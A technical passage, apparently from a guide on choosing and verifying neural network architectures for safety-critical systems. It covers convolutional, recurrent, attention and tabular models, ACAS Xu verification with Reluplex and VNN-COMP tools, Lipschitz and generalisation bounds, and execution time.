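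Most safety projects have thousands of images of their own, and recent evidence at that scale is mixed. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) compares networks trained to predict from an image how easily fluid flows through a porous material. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had almost stopped improving at 12,800 training images. The transformers needed more images, and only one caught up with ConvNeXt, using all 16,000. A review of earlier comparisons in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, also favours convolutional networks for small and medium-sized medical image collections.

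By contrast, *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with very small patches beat ResNets on all seven two-dimensional medical datasets, though results on three-dimensional scans were mixed. But the study fine-tuned its transformers from existing weights and took the ResNet figures from an older benchmark paper, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

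Pre-training makes such comparisons harder to interpret. *DINOv3* (2025) describes training a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, then training much smaller networks, including ConvNeXt models, to imitate it. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) lists these ConvNeXt models at 29 to 198 million parameters and describes them as designed to run on devices. Engineers can therefore install a convolutional network and still benefit from a transformer trained on about 1.7 billion images. For a project with little data, the available pre-trained weights may matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

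### Sensor sequences

Readings from a vibration sensor or a pressure gauge come in order, and their meaning depends on what happened earlier. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, as convolution does at every position in an image. This suits processes that follow the same rules at every moment. It is a poor fit for a machine whose behavior gradually changes with wear, unless the inputs also show the wear.

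Simple recurrent networks have trouble retaining information over many steps because they multiply their stored state by the same weight at each one. If the weight is 0.9, the influence of a reading falls to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its original size after 100 steps. If the weight is 1.1, the influence grows to nearly 14,000 times its original size. Training has the same problem because it passes each error back through the same multiplications.

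Gated memory gives the network control over this factor. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, the standard modern form of the update is

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

where c is the stored value and g is the candidate for new content. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from the current reading and its own previous output. If f stays at 0.99, 37% of a stored value remains after 100 steps. If it drops to 0, the network forgets the value at once. The assumption is now weaker: the past may matter for a long or a short time, and training decides which signals to keep.

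Temporal convolution applies filters along time instead:

y(t) = b + w(0) · x(t) + w(1) · x(t − d) + w(2) · x(t − 2d)

The filter uses only present and past readings, and d sets the gap between them. Eight such layers, with gaps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, cover 511 readings, or about five seconds at 100 readings a second.

This fixed window is useful for safety because a corrupted reading can affect the output for at most 511 steps, whereas a recurrent network may carry its effect forward indefinitely. The window is also a weakness when evidence builds up slowly. For example, a bearing that heats up over ten minutes may look normal in every five-second window.

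All three designs normally measure time in steps rather than seconds. If a sensor drops readings or changes its sampling rate, the same physical event produces a different input, so engineers need to resample the data or supply the time gaps as an extra input.

#### Forecasting

For a while, a simple linear model seemed to be the best neural network for long-range forecasting. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) compared transformers designed for the task with a single linear layer, and the linear layer generally did better. *QuLTSF* (2024) describes the variants NLinear and DLinear. NLinear subtracts the latest value from the inputs and adds it back at the end, so it forecasts changes from the present level. DLinear separates a smoothed trend from the remainder and trains one linear layer for each.

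Simple mathematics explains much of this success. A regular wave with a period of p steps obeys the rule

x(t+1) = 2 cos(2π/p) · x(t) − x(t−1)

which is linear, so two past values are enough to continue the wave exactly. For hourly readings with a daily cycle, the first weight is 2 cos 15°, or 1.93. For a twelve-hour cycle it is 1.73, so weights that are right for one machine can be wrong for another. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) indeed reports that linear models struggle when several series have varying periods or when a signal has no period. The 2022 study adds that a linear layer has difficulty with change points, where the behaviour of the series suddenly changes, and these may be the moments a safety monitor exists to catch.

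Since then, attention has moved to pre-trained forecasters, also called time series foundation models. Their developers train one network, often a transformer, on a large collection of series. Users then give it the history of a new series and get a forecast without retraining it, which is called zero-shot use.

These models now do well against older methods. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists results from a snapshot of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, in which all three of the pre-trained models listed have lower error than every statistical or neural baseline listed. A model may score well because its training data included the test series, so newer benchmarks try to prevent this. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which uses a live collection, found that pre-trained models consistently beat classical statistical ones on ten datasets. Moirai-2.0 was best at probabilistic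 forecasts and TimesFM-2.5 was strong on single-value forecasts, but no model was best on every test.

It is less clear whether pre-trained forecasting models beat a network that engineers have tuned for one task. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites some benchmarks in which they did not and others in which statistical methods beat them on irregular series. The paper on the forecaster *$t_0$* (2026) cites evidence that the best ones now do beat tuned models on public benchmarks. These results may differ only because they come from different models and dates. Users can also tune the pre-trained models, which consistently improved accuracy in the tests reported in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026).

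The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of network. In the $t_0$ tests, giving the same trained model related variables whose future values were known, such as a planned schedule, raised its skill score by 6.3 points. Variables known only for the past added 2.7 points.

Average accuracy also leaves out properties that a safety case needs. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites tests on six public datasets in which the predicted probabilities of five pre-trained models became less reliable as they forecast further ahead. Size also matters. A linear layer that forecasts 10 values from the last 100 has 1,010 parameters, while the newest $t_0$ model has 256 million. An engineer can read from the linear layer's parameters how much each past reading contributes. For a signal with a steady cycle, the linear layer is a sensible first candidate, and a larger model should replace it only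 if it performs better on the project's own data.

### Text

In text, a word may depend on another several sentences away. Attention connects any two positions directly, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect such distant words, and a recurrent network would have to carry information about the earlier word through every step in between.

The network first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, attention computes

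softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each query. The product QKᵀ gives one score for every pair of tokens. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that each token's weights are positive and add up to 1. The last step uses them to average the values. If a token has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three positions, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Each score is a sum of d products, and if these are independent with a typical size of 1, the sum has a typical size of √d. For d = 64 that is 8, and without the division softmax would often put almost all the weight on one token.

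Attention by itself ignores order, so it would treat "valve A closed before valve B" and "valve B closed before valve A" as the same collection of words. Transformers therefore need some form of position encoding. An absolute encoding adds a list of numbers to each token that depends on the token's position in the text. A relative encoding adjusts the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens, so the relationships within a sentence can stay the same when the sentence appears later in the text. The choice of encoding also affects how the model handles inputs longer than any in training.

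Attention makes few assumptions about which words belong together, so a model has to learn this from a lot of text. This is why most projects start from a pre-trained model. Attention also takes a lot of computation, because it scores every pair of tokens, and n tokens have n² pairs. A report of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores for each attention operation, and one of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million.

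Some variants avoid this growth by removing the softmax. They can then compute KᵀV first, which gives a small matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text, and multiply Q by it afterwards. For 10,000 tokens and d = 64, this takes about 156 times fewer multiplications. Standard attention can't use this order because the softmax must be applied to the scores before they are multiplied by V. The variant without softmax therefore computes a different function, and engineers have to test it separately.

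Simple methods can still beat transformers on some text tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of predictions from tables, compared a transformer with eight billion parameters to TF-IDF as ways of turning text columns into numbers. TF-IDF counts words, gives rare ones more weight and ignores their order. The transformer gave the better result in 78% of cases where entries averaged up to 50 characters, but in only 6% where they were longer. The study kept just 32 numbers of the transformer's output, which may have lost detail. Even so, word counts are a sensible first choice for a team that wants to sort maintenance notes by topic.

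### Tables

The order of the columns in a table of plant measurements carries no information, whether temperature is next to pressure or ten columns away. Convolution detects patterns among neighbouring inputs. It has no advantage here, so the usual candidates are small fully connected networks and ensembles of decision trees.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the pressure is above 7 bar, and gives a constant output at the end of each path. Gradient boosting builds an ensemble one tree at a time, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the outputs of all the trees.

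The two methods suit different shapes. If an alarm must sound above 7 bar, a tree needs one question. A ReLU network with an ordinary output can only approximate the jump, for instance with

ReLU(k(x − 7)) − ReLU(k(x − 7) − 1)

which climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 1/k. A steady slope is the opposite case. One ReLU unit reproduces y = x between 0 and 1 exactly, while a single tree needs 50 constant steps to stay within 0.01 of it.

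Trees also depend only on the order of the values in each column. Replacing every pressure with its logarithm doesn't change how a tree can split the training data, but it gives a network very different inputs. This makes trees convenient for raw data with a few extreme values.

In 2022, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* could treat the superiority of trees as a fact in need of explanation. Its benchmark had 45 datasets. In *OmniTabBench* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues assembled 3,030 and found no overall winner. On the 1,815 that were small enough for TabPFN v2, a transformer pre-trained on artificial tables, they took the best result from each group of methods:

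| Method | Share of datasets won | Mean number of rows | Categorical columns | Mean skewness of columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 31.6% | 6,144 | 44% | 0.80 |
| Neural networks trained on the dataset | 33.9% | 8,260 | 57% | 0.65 |
| TabPFN v2 | 34.5% | 2,773 | 37% | 0.63 |

The last three columns describe the datasets that each method won. Categorical columns hold labels such as a valve type, and skewness measures how lopsided a column's values are. Trees won on lopsided data, which fits the theory. But Jiang and colleagues used default settings and clipped numerical columns at the 5th and 95th percentiles before training any model. Clipping removes the extremes, which are often the values a safety function has to handle. A plain network with two hidden layers was not competitive, so the networks' share of wins depends on more refined designs. The rankings also changed considerably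 on random samples of fewer than 50 datasets, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

TabPFN and its successors work by in-context learning. The user supplies the training rows together with the new row, and the network makes a prediction in one pass without changing its parameters. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares this to nearest-neighbour methods, in which the prediction is a weighted average of known answers and similar rows get more weight. Because changing one row of the training table can change the predictions, engineers have to freeze and check the table as well as freeze the parameters.

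Tabular foundation models have improved quickly. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting default and on 6 of 7 for predicting the size of the loss. Its successor, TabPFN-3.5, ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), according to a report by its developer, Prior Labs (*TabPFN-3.5*, 2026). TabPFN-3.5 led AutoGluon 1.6 extreme, an automatic system that tunes and combines models, by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons.

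Most such benchmarks test on randomly chosen rows, but a safety engineer more often wants to know how a model will perform on next year's data or at a new site. *Beyond IID* covers these cases with 142 datasets and 11 models. For some datasets it tests only on later rows, and for others it keeps whole groups, such as a hospital or a country, out of the training data. Pre-trained models did best on small tables with random test rows. Tuned trees and fully connected networks did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on unseen groups. In a joint analysis, only large table size and unseen groups clearly explained where the pre-trained models fell behind. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs or helped develop the pre-trained models, so they had little reason to exaggerate those models' weaknesses.

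TabPFN-3.5 narrows the gap, and Prior Labs ranks it first overall on the same benchmark, but combinations of tuned fully connected networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best alternatives for unseen groups, though for some datasets Prior Labs gave its models the group labels that the original procedure removes.

The gain in accuracy makes the model harder to analyze. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and above 128,000 training rows, its computing time grows with the square of the number of rows. A small fully connected network or a tree ensemble is far easier to check. Jiang and colleagues recommend trying boosted trees as a quick test before developing anything complex. This is also good advice for a safety project, because if the trees meet the requirement, the project may not need a neural network.

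### Point clouds and graphs

A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, produces a set of points in space. The order in which the points appear in the file has no meaning, so the network should give the same answer for any order. PointNet, which Charles Qi and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2017, achieves this by applying the same small network h to every point, taking the largest value of each feature over all points, and passing the results to a second network g:

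y = g(max h(x₁), h(x₂), …, h(xₙ))

The maximum over the points does not depend on their order, but it discards information about how neighbouring points are arranged, which later designs add back. A single stray point from dust or rain can also determine the maximum.

Graph networks suit data made of objects and links, such as a power grid or a system of pipes. In each layer, the network combines each object's values with a sum or average of its neighbours' values, using the same weights throughout the graph. Three layers therefore carry information across at most three links. The design relies on the links being correct. If the graph is built from a plant drawing that omits a pipe, a pressure change at one end of that pipe cannot directly affect the network's prediction for the other end.

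## Characterising behaviour in expected conditions

After training a network, engineers have to establish how it behaves across its operating domain. Tests check one input at a time. For some architectures, engineers can also prove properties that hold for every input in a region. The scope of these proofs depends largely on the network's layers and activation functions.

### Bounds and cases

Each ReLU unit has two modes, active (the weighted sum of its inputs, plus its bias, is positive) and inactive (it outputs zero). If an analyst fixes the mode of every unit, each network output becomes a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, and the conditions for those modes become linear inequalities. ReLU networks are therefore piecewise linear. This helps verification because linear programming can find the exact maximum of a weighted sum under linear inequalities.

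Suppose the example network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), must never output more than 1.5 while both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The check that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each operation. Both hidden sums lie between −1 and 1, so both units give between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the two units. The first reaches 1 only when x2 is 0 and the second only when x2 is 1, so they cannot both reach 1 at once.

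A verifier can recover the connection by treating each combination of modes as a separate case.

| Active units | Conditions | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |
| h1 only | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| h2 only | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| Neither | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 1, so the requirement holds with room to spare.

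Case splitting also finds faults. In the faulty version of this network, training had produced h2 = ReLU(x1 − 1.5x2), and two tests that covered every branch did not reveal the error. With both units active, the faulty output is 2x1 − 2.5x2. This reaches 2 at (1, 0), so a verifier would return that input as a counterexample to the limit of 1.5.

Most current verifiers use better bounds to avoid as many cases as they can. Let l and u be the lowest and highest possible values of a unit's sum z, with l below zero and u above it. Then

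ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

because the right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Here l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. When the verifier adds these, x2 cancels and leaves y ≤ x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This method, linear bound propagation, proves the requirement without any splitting.

Verifying a stricter limit of 1.2 requires both bounding and splitting. If h1 is inactive, the output is h2 and the linear bound is 1, so the limit holds. If h1 is active, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits again on h2 and finds a maximum of 1 in each half. It therefore examines three cases instead of four. This combination is called branch and bound, and it can greatly reduce the computation needed for a large network.

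### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so n units have up to 2^n combinations of modes. For 30 units that is about a billion, and for 300 it is about 2 × 10^90. Many of these combinations can never occur, especially when the network has few inputs, but a verifier has to determine which ones.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output violate a given linear property. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause contains three variables or their negations, such as "A or B or not C".

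The proof turns any such list into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of q is 1 − q, and one ReLU unit computes a clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This gives 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds up the clause values, so with 50 clauses it reaches 50 only if every clause is true. Further ReLU units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether the output reaches 50 therefore solves the logic problem.

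If a verifier could check every ReLU network in polynomial time, every NP-complete problem could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers train are often much easier to verify.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees a second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees a second). The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

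Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter all 45 take up about 2.4 megabytes.

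Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong outputs between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex to rule this out for whole regions of inputs. It extends simplex, the classic linear programming algorithm, by letting a ReLU unit's output temporarily differ from the value its weighted input sum requires while the search continues.

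The smallest example in the Reluplex paper is a network with two hidden units whose output equals its input between 0 and 1, and Reluplex has to determine whether the output can be at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sums consistent, it also raises the first hidden unit's output to 0.5, which no longer matches that unit's sum of 0. It repairs the mismatch by raising the sum, then raises the input, and reaches a valid answer without splitting any unit into its two cases, active and inactive. On larger networks, it split a unit only after five failed repairs. It also tightened the bounds on values as it went, and after it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

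General-purpose solvers could not keep up. On eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each, two of them solved none, two solved two and one solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that matter for flight:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
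| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaches from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
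| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The 35 networks that broke the second property strongly favoured repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, which meant that the written property was stricter than necessary. The counterexample after "weak left", however, was a real error, because the network's output for that input contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

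Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that no change of up to δ in any input alters the network's advice. At one of five chosen points, the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. At another point, proving robustness took four hours for δ = 0.1 and six seconds for δ = 0.01, since fewer units can change mode in a smaller region. Because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, its proofs were not fully rigorous, although it checked the accumulated error.

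#### From properties to collisions

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each covers one output of one network, while a real encounter involves a sequence of advisories and the aircraft's response to them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the advisories and the aircraft's response together. They assumed that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advisories instantly, its turns are ideal and the intruder flies straight.

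Bak and Tran's method starts from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. It works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks would have issued the advice in question. It rounds positions to a grid so that there are finitely many to check. If a path leads back to a starting point outside the system's range of about 11 miles, the rounded system can fail. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they also found collisions in the original system, despite making assumptions that favoured it.

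This approach only requires running the networks, so it works for any architecture with few inputs. It also shows that a safety case can't rely only on properties of the network, because most of the ACAS Xu properties held for a system that could still collide with another aircraft.

Other researchers have changed the design. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a final layer that corrects outputs that would break a specification. The paper counts 36 of the 45 networks as violating the standard specifications, though this includes the 35 whose behaviour the engineers had accepted. With the added layer, all 36 satisfied their specifications. Such a layer guarantees this by construction, whatever values training gives to the other layers.

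Matching the original table is a stricter aim. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared networks with the table point by point and found them markedly less accurate on turn advisories than on no-conflict entries. Average accuracy hides this difference. If 5% of situations call for a turn, a network with 99% accuracy could be wrong in a fifth of those situations.

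The hybrid Safety Net design removes such errors by using a small correction table to store every case where the network disagrees with the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats the original table as the specification, so checking that the system matches it exactly checks all the requirements. The paper studies how the activation function, depth, width and output encoding affect the combined size of the network and corrections. With the corrections in place, the choice of architecture affects how much memory the system needs, but not whether its answers match the original table.

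### Which networks verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between these tools. The organisers run all entries on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The main track had 24 groups of problems, up from 16 in the 2025 contest, which is described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

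Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the one about strong turns that had defeated Reluplex. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on some of the groups show which layers and sizes are within reach:

| Network | Layers and activations | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
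|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected, ReLU | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolution, ReLU | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid control | ReLU, sigmoid, sine and cosine | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| ResNets for small images | Convolution, skip connections, ReLU | 2.5–3.8 million | 337 of 400 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | Convolution, max-pooling, ReLU | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
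| Traffic-sign classifiers | Convolution, sign function | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | Attention, softmax | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGG-16 problems. Some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most ReLU units with a fixed mode. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, made them harder by removing those that a simple method could settle. The transformers still had only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and their designers had replaced the usual normalisation with a kind that is easier to verify. Results for them are therefore weak evidence about the large transformers in commercial use.

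The activation function also affects how well a network can be verified. The traffic-sign networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1, and straight lines bound this jump only loosely. No tool proved any property of these networks, and all 36 of the winner's answers for them were counterexamples. Verifiers also differ in the architectures they support. The winner handles recurrent layers and transformers, but another entrant, Bright, handles only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU.

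Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. One group of problems came from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units have an uncertain mode. Engineers can instead make verification easier by training networks to have tight bounds. The contest included image classifiers trained this way, and their developer compared two widths with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The images come from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, and the verifier allowed each brightness value to change by up to 2 steps out of 255.

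| Network | Accuracy | Images with correct label and proof of robustness | Images with no answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier could prove less about it. The narrower one may be the better choice for a project that relies on proof.

#### What the proofs cover

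The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so a single property can cover a large part of the operating domain, such as all intruders beyond a certain distance. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway, so proofs about image networks usually cover only small changes to particular recorded images. Even a thousand such proofs leave nearly all of the domain unexamined.

Some researchers get around this by attaching a second network that generates the images. In a set of contest problems about an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, the generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs and can cover a whole range of positions, and nine tools solved all 60 of these problems. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and real cameras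 may produce others.

Engineers also have to trust the verifier. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as true, far more than the winner, but it made ten errors on other problems. The α,β-CROWN team had removed most transformer problems with counterexamples before submitting the set, so a tool that wrongly answered "true" there would rarely have been detected. SobolBox, which searches by sampling, can report that a property holds without proving it.

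Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Good verifiers are evidently becoming easier to write, so a project can reasonably check its important results with two independent verifiers.

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the product's chip rounds numbers. Suppose converting the example network to a smaller number format changes its bias from −1 to −0.98. Its maximum output rises from 1 to 1.02, which exceeds a limit of 1 but not a limit of 1.5. A proof with a margin is more likely to hold after conversion, but engineers should still verify the converted network.

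### Limits on sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change. A function f has the constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K |x − x′|

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If sensor noise changes each input by at most 0.01 and K is 2, the output changes by at most 0.02. Unlike a proof about one region, this holds everywhere at once.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) describes a simple way to find such a limit for fully connected and convolutional networks by computing a constant for each layer and multiplying the constants together. ReLU has a constant of 1, so only the weights affect the product. In the example network, each hidden sum can change by at most twice the largest input change, and the output adds two hidden units, which doubles the limit again to 4. The true constant is 2, because the steepest linear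 functions in the four regions are 2x1, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2, and the absolute values of the weights in each add up to 2.

The method always gives a valid limit, but the overestimates from each layer multiply. If the estimate for each of ten layers overstates the change by a factor of two, the final limit is about 1,000 times too high. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described above), even for these architectures.

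Standard dot-product attention has no such constant at all, as the earlier example with the values a, t and −t suggested. Kim and colleagues prove this for sequences of N tokens by looking at a token whose value is 0. In the simplest case, with one number per token and learned weights of 1, its output changes with its own value at a rate of

1/N + the variance of the N values

A small change to the token shifts attention towards the larger values, and the shift has a larger effect when the values are far apart. Their variance has no upper limit, so no single K works for all inputs.

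An engineer can restore a limit by restricting the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this a minor restriction in practice because real inputs are finite. The resulting limit may still be too large to be useful. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known limits for attention grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. A safety case that relies on such a limit therefore has to state the largest permitted input and the longest permitted sequence, and the product has to enforce both.

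Kim and colleagues propose an alternative to standard attention that scores two tokens by the distance between them and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. This layer has a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, which limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. When change is measured as the largest change in any single value, the limit grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Pre-trained transformers use standard attention, so a project that wants this guarantee would probably have to train its own model.

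### What a test result guarantees

Engineers who cannot prove a property can still estimate how often the network will be wrong. A generalisation bound limits how much worse it can do on new inputs than on the inputs its developers have measured. For a network that nobody changes after seeing the test data, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality gives

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

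where n is the number of independent test inputs and δ is the chance that the statement is false. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 1%, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. The architecture does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is equally strong for a network with two hidden units and for a large transformer.

If developers compare M networks on the same test data and keep the best, they must replace 1/δ with M/δ. For 1,000 networks, the margin grows to 2.4 points. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, accepts such comparisons but warns that developers must control them carefully or lose the guarantee.

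The architecture does matter for bounds that use only the training data. Training could have produced any network in the family, so M has to include all of them. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, and if each is stored in 32 bits, there are 2^425,760 possible networks. With 10,000 training examples, the margin is 384 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%. Reducing it to 5 points would require 59 million examples.

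Researchers have looked for tighter bounds that depend on other features, such as the size of the weights. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, reviews these methods and lists misunderstanding them as a common pitfall. Networks that score better on some measures based on the size of the weights tend to do worse on new data, so an engineer who used such a measure to choose between architectures could easily pick the wrong one. Using a separate test set is simpler and usually gives a much tighter bound.

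All these bounds assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the measured ones. Cima and colleagues say that checking this assumption is essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 1% of daytime images and 10% of images taken at dusk. If 5% of the test images show dusk and the rest show daytime, the expected error rate is 1.45%. An operator who flies half of all approaches at dusk and the rest in daytime should expect 5.5%, even though every image lies inside the operating domain and the test was done correctly.

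The bounds also describe averages, so errors could still cluster in one dangerous situation, as they did for the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers therefore need enough test data for each dangerous situation.

Cima and colleagues add that the guarantee must still hold after developers convert the network to run on the product's hardware. If the converted network produces different outputs, the developers have to test it again or show how much the conversion can change the outputs.

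### Execution time

Correct advice that arrives too late can be as dangerous as wrong advice. Cima and colleagues include execution time and memory use among the checks on the deployed network. An engineer can learn a good deal about both from the architecture before training starts.

| Design | Work for each input | What can change it | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers | The same operations every time | Only the input size, if it varies | Fixed input size |
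| Recurrent loop | The same operations for each time step | Number of steps | One step per reading, or a maximum length |
| Expert routing | The same number of experts for each token | How many tokens need the same expert | Maximum number of tokens per expert |
| Token-by-token generation | One run of the network for each new token | Length of the answer | Maximum number of tokens |

An ACAS Xu network performs 13,000 multiplications each time it runs, whatever the input. The running time can still vary a little, because data may be in fast or slow memory and other programs may be using the same chip, so engineers measure or analyse the slowest case on the real hardware.

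A recurrent network has a predictable running time if it processes each reading once, as it arrives. An LSTM with 10 inputs and 50 units needs about 12,000 multiplications for its weight matrices at each step. If the software instead reprocesses the whole recording whenever a new reading arrives, each update takes about 1.2 million multiplications when the recording has 100 readings and 12 million when it has 1,000. Some designs repeat a step until the result stops changing, so their running time has no fixed limit unless the developer sets a maximum number of repetitions.

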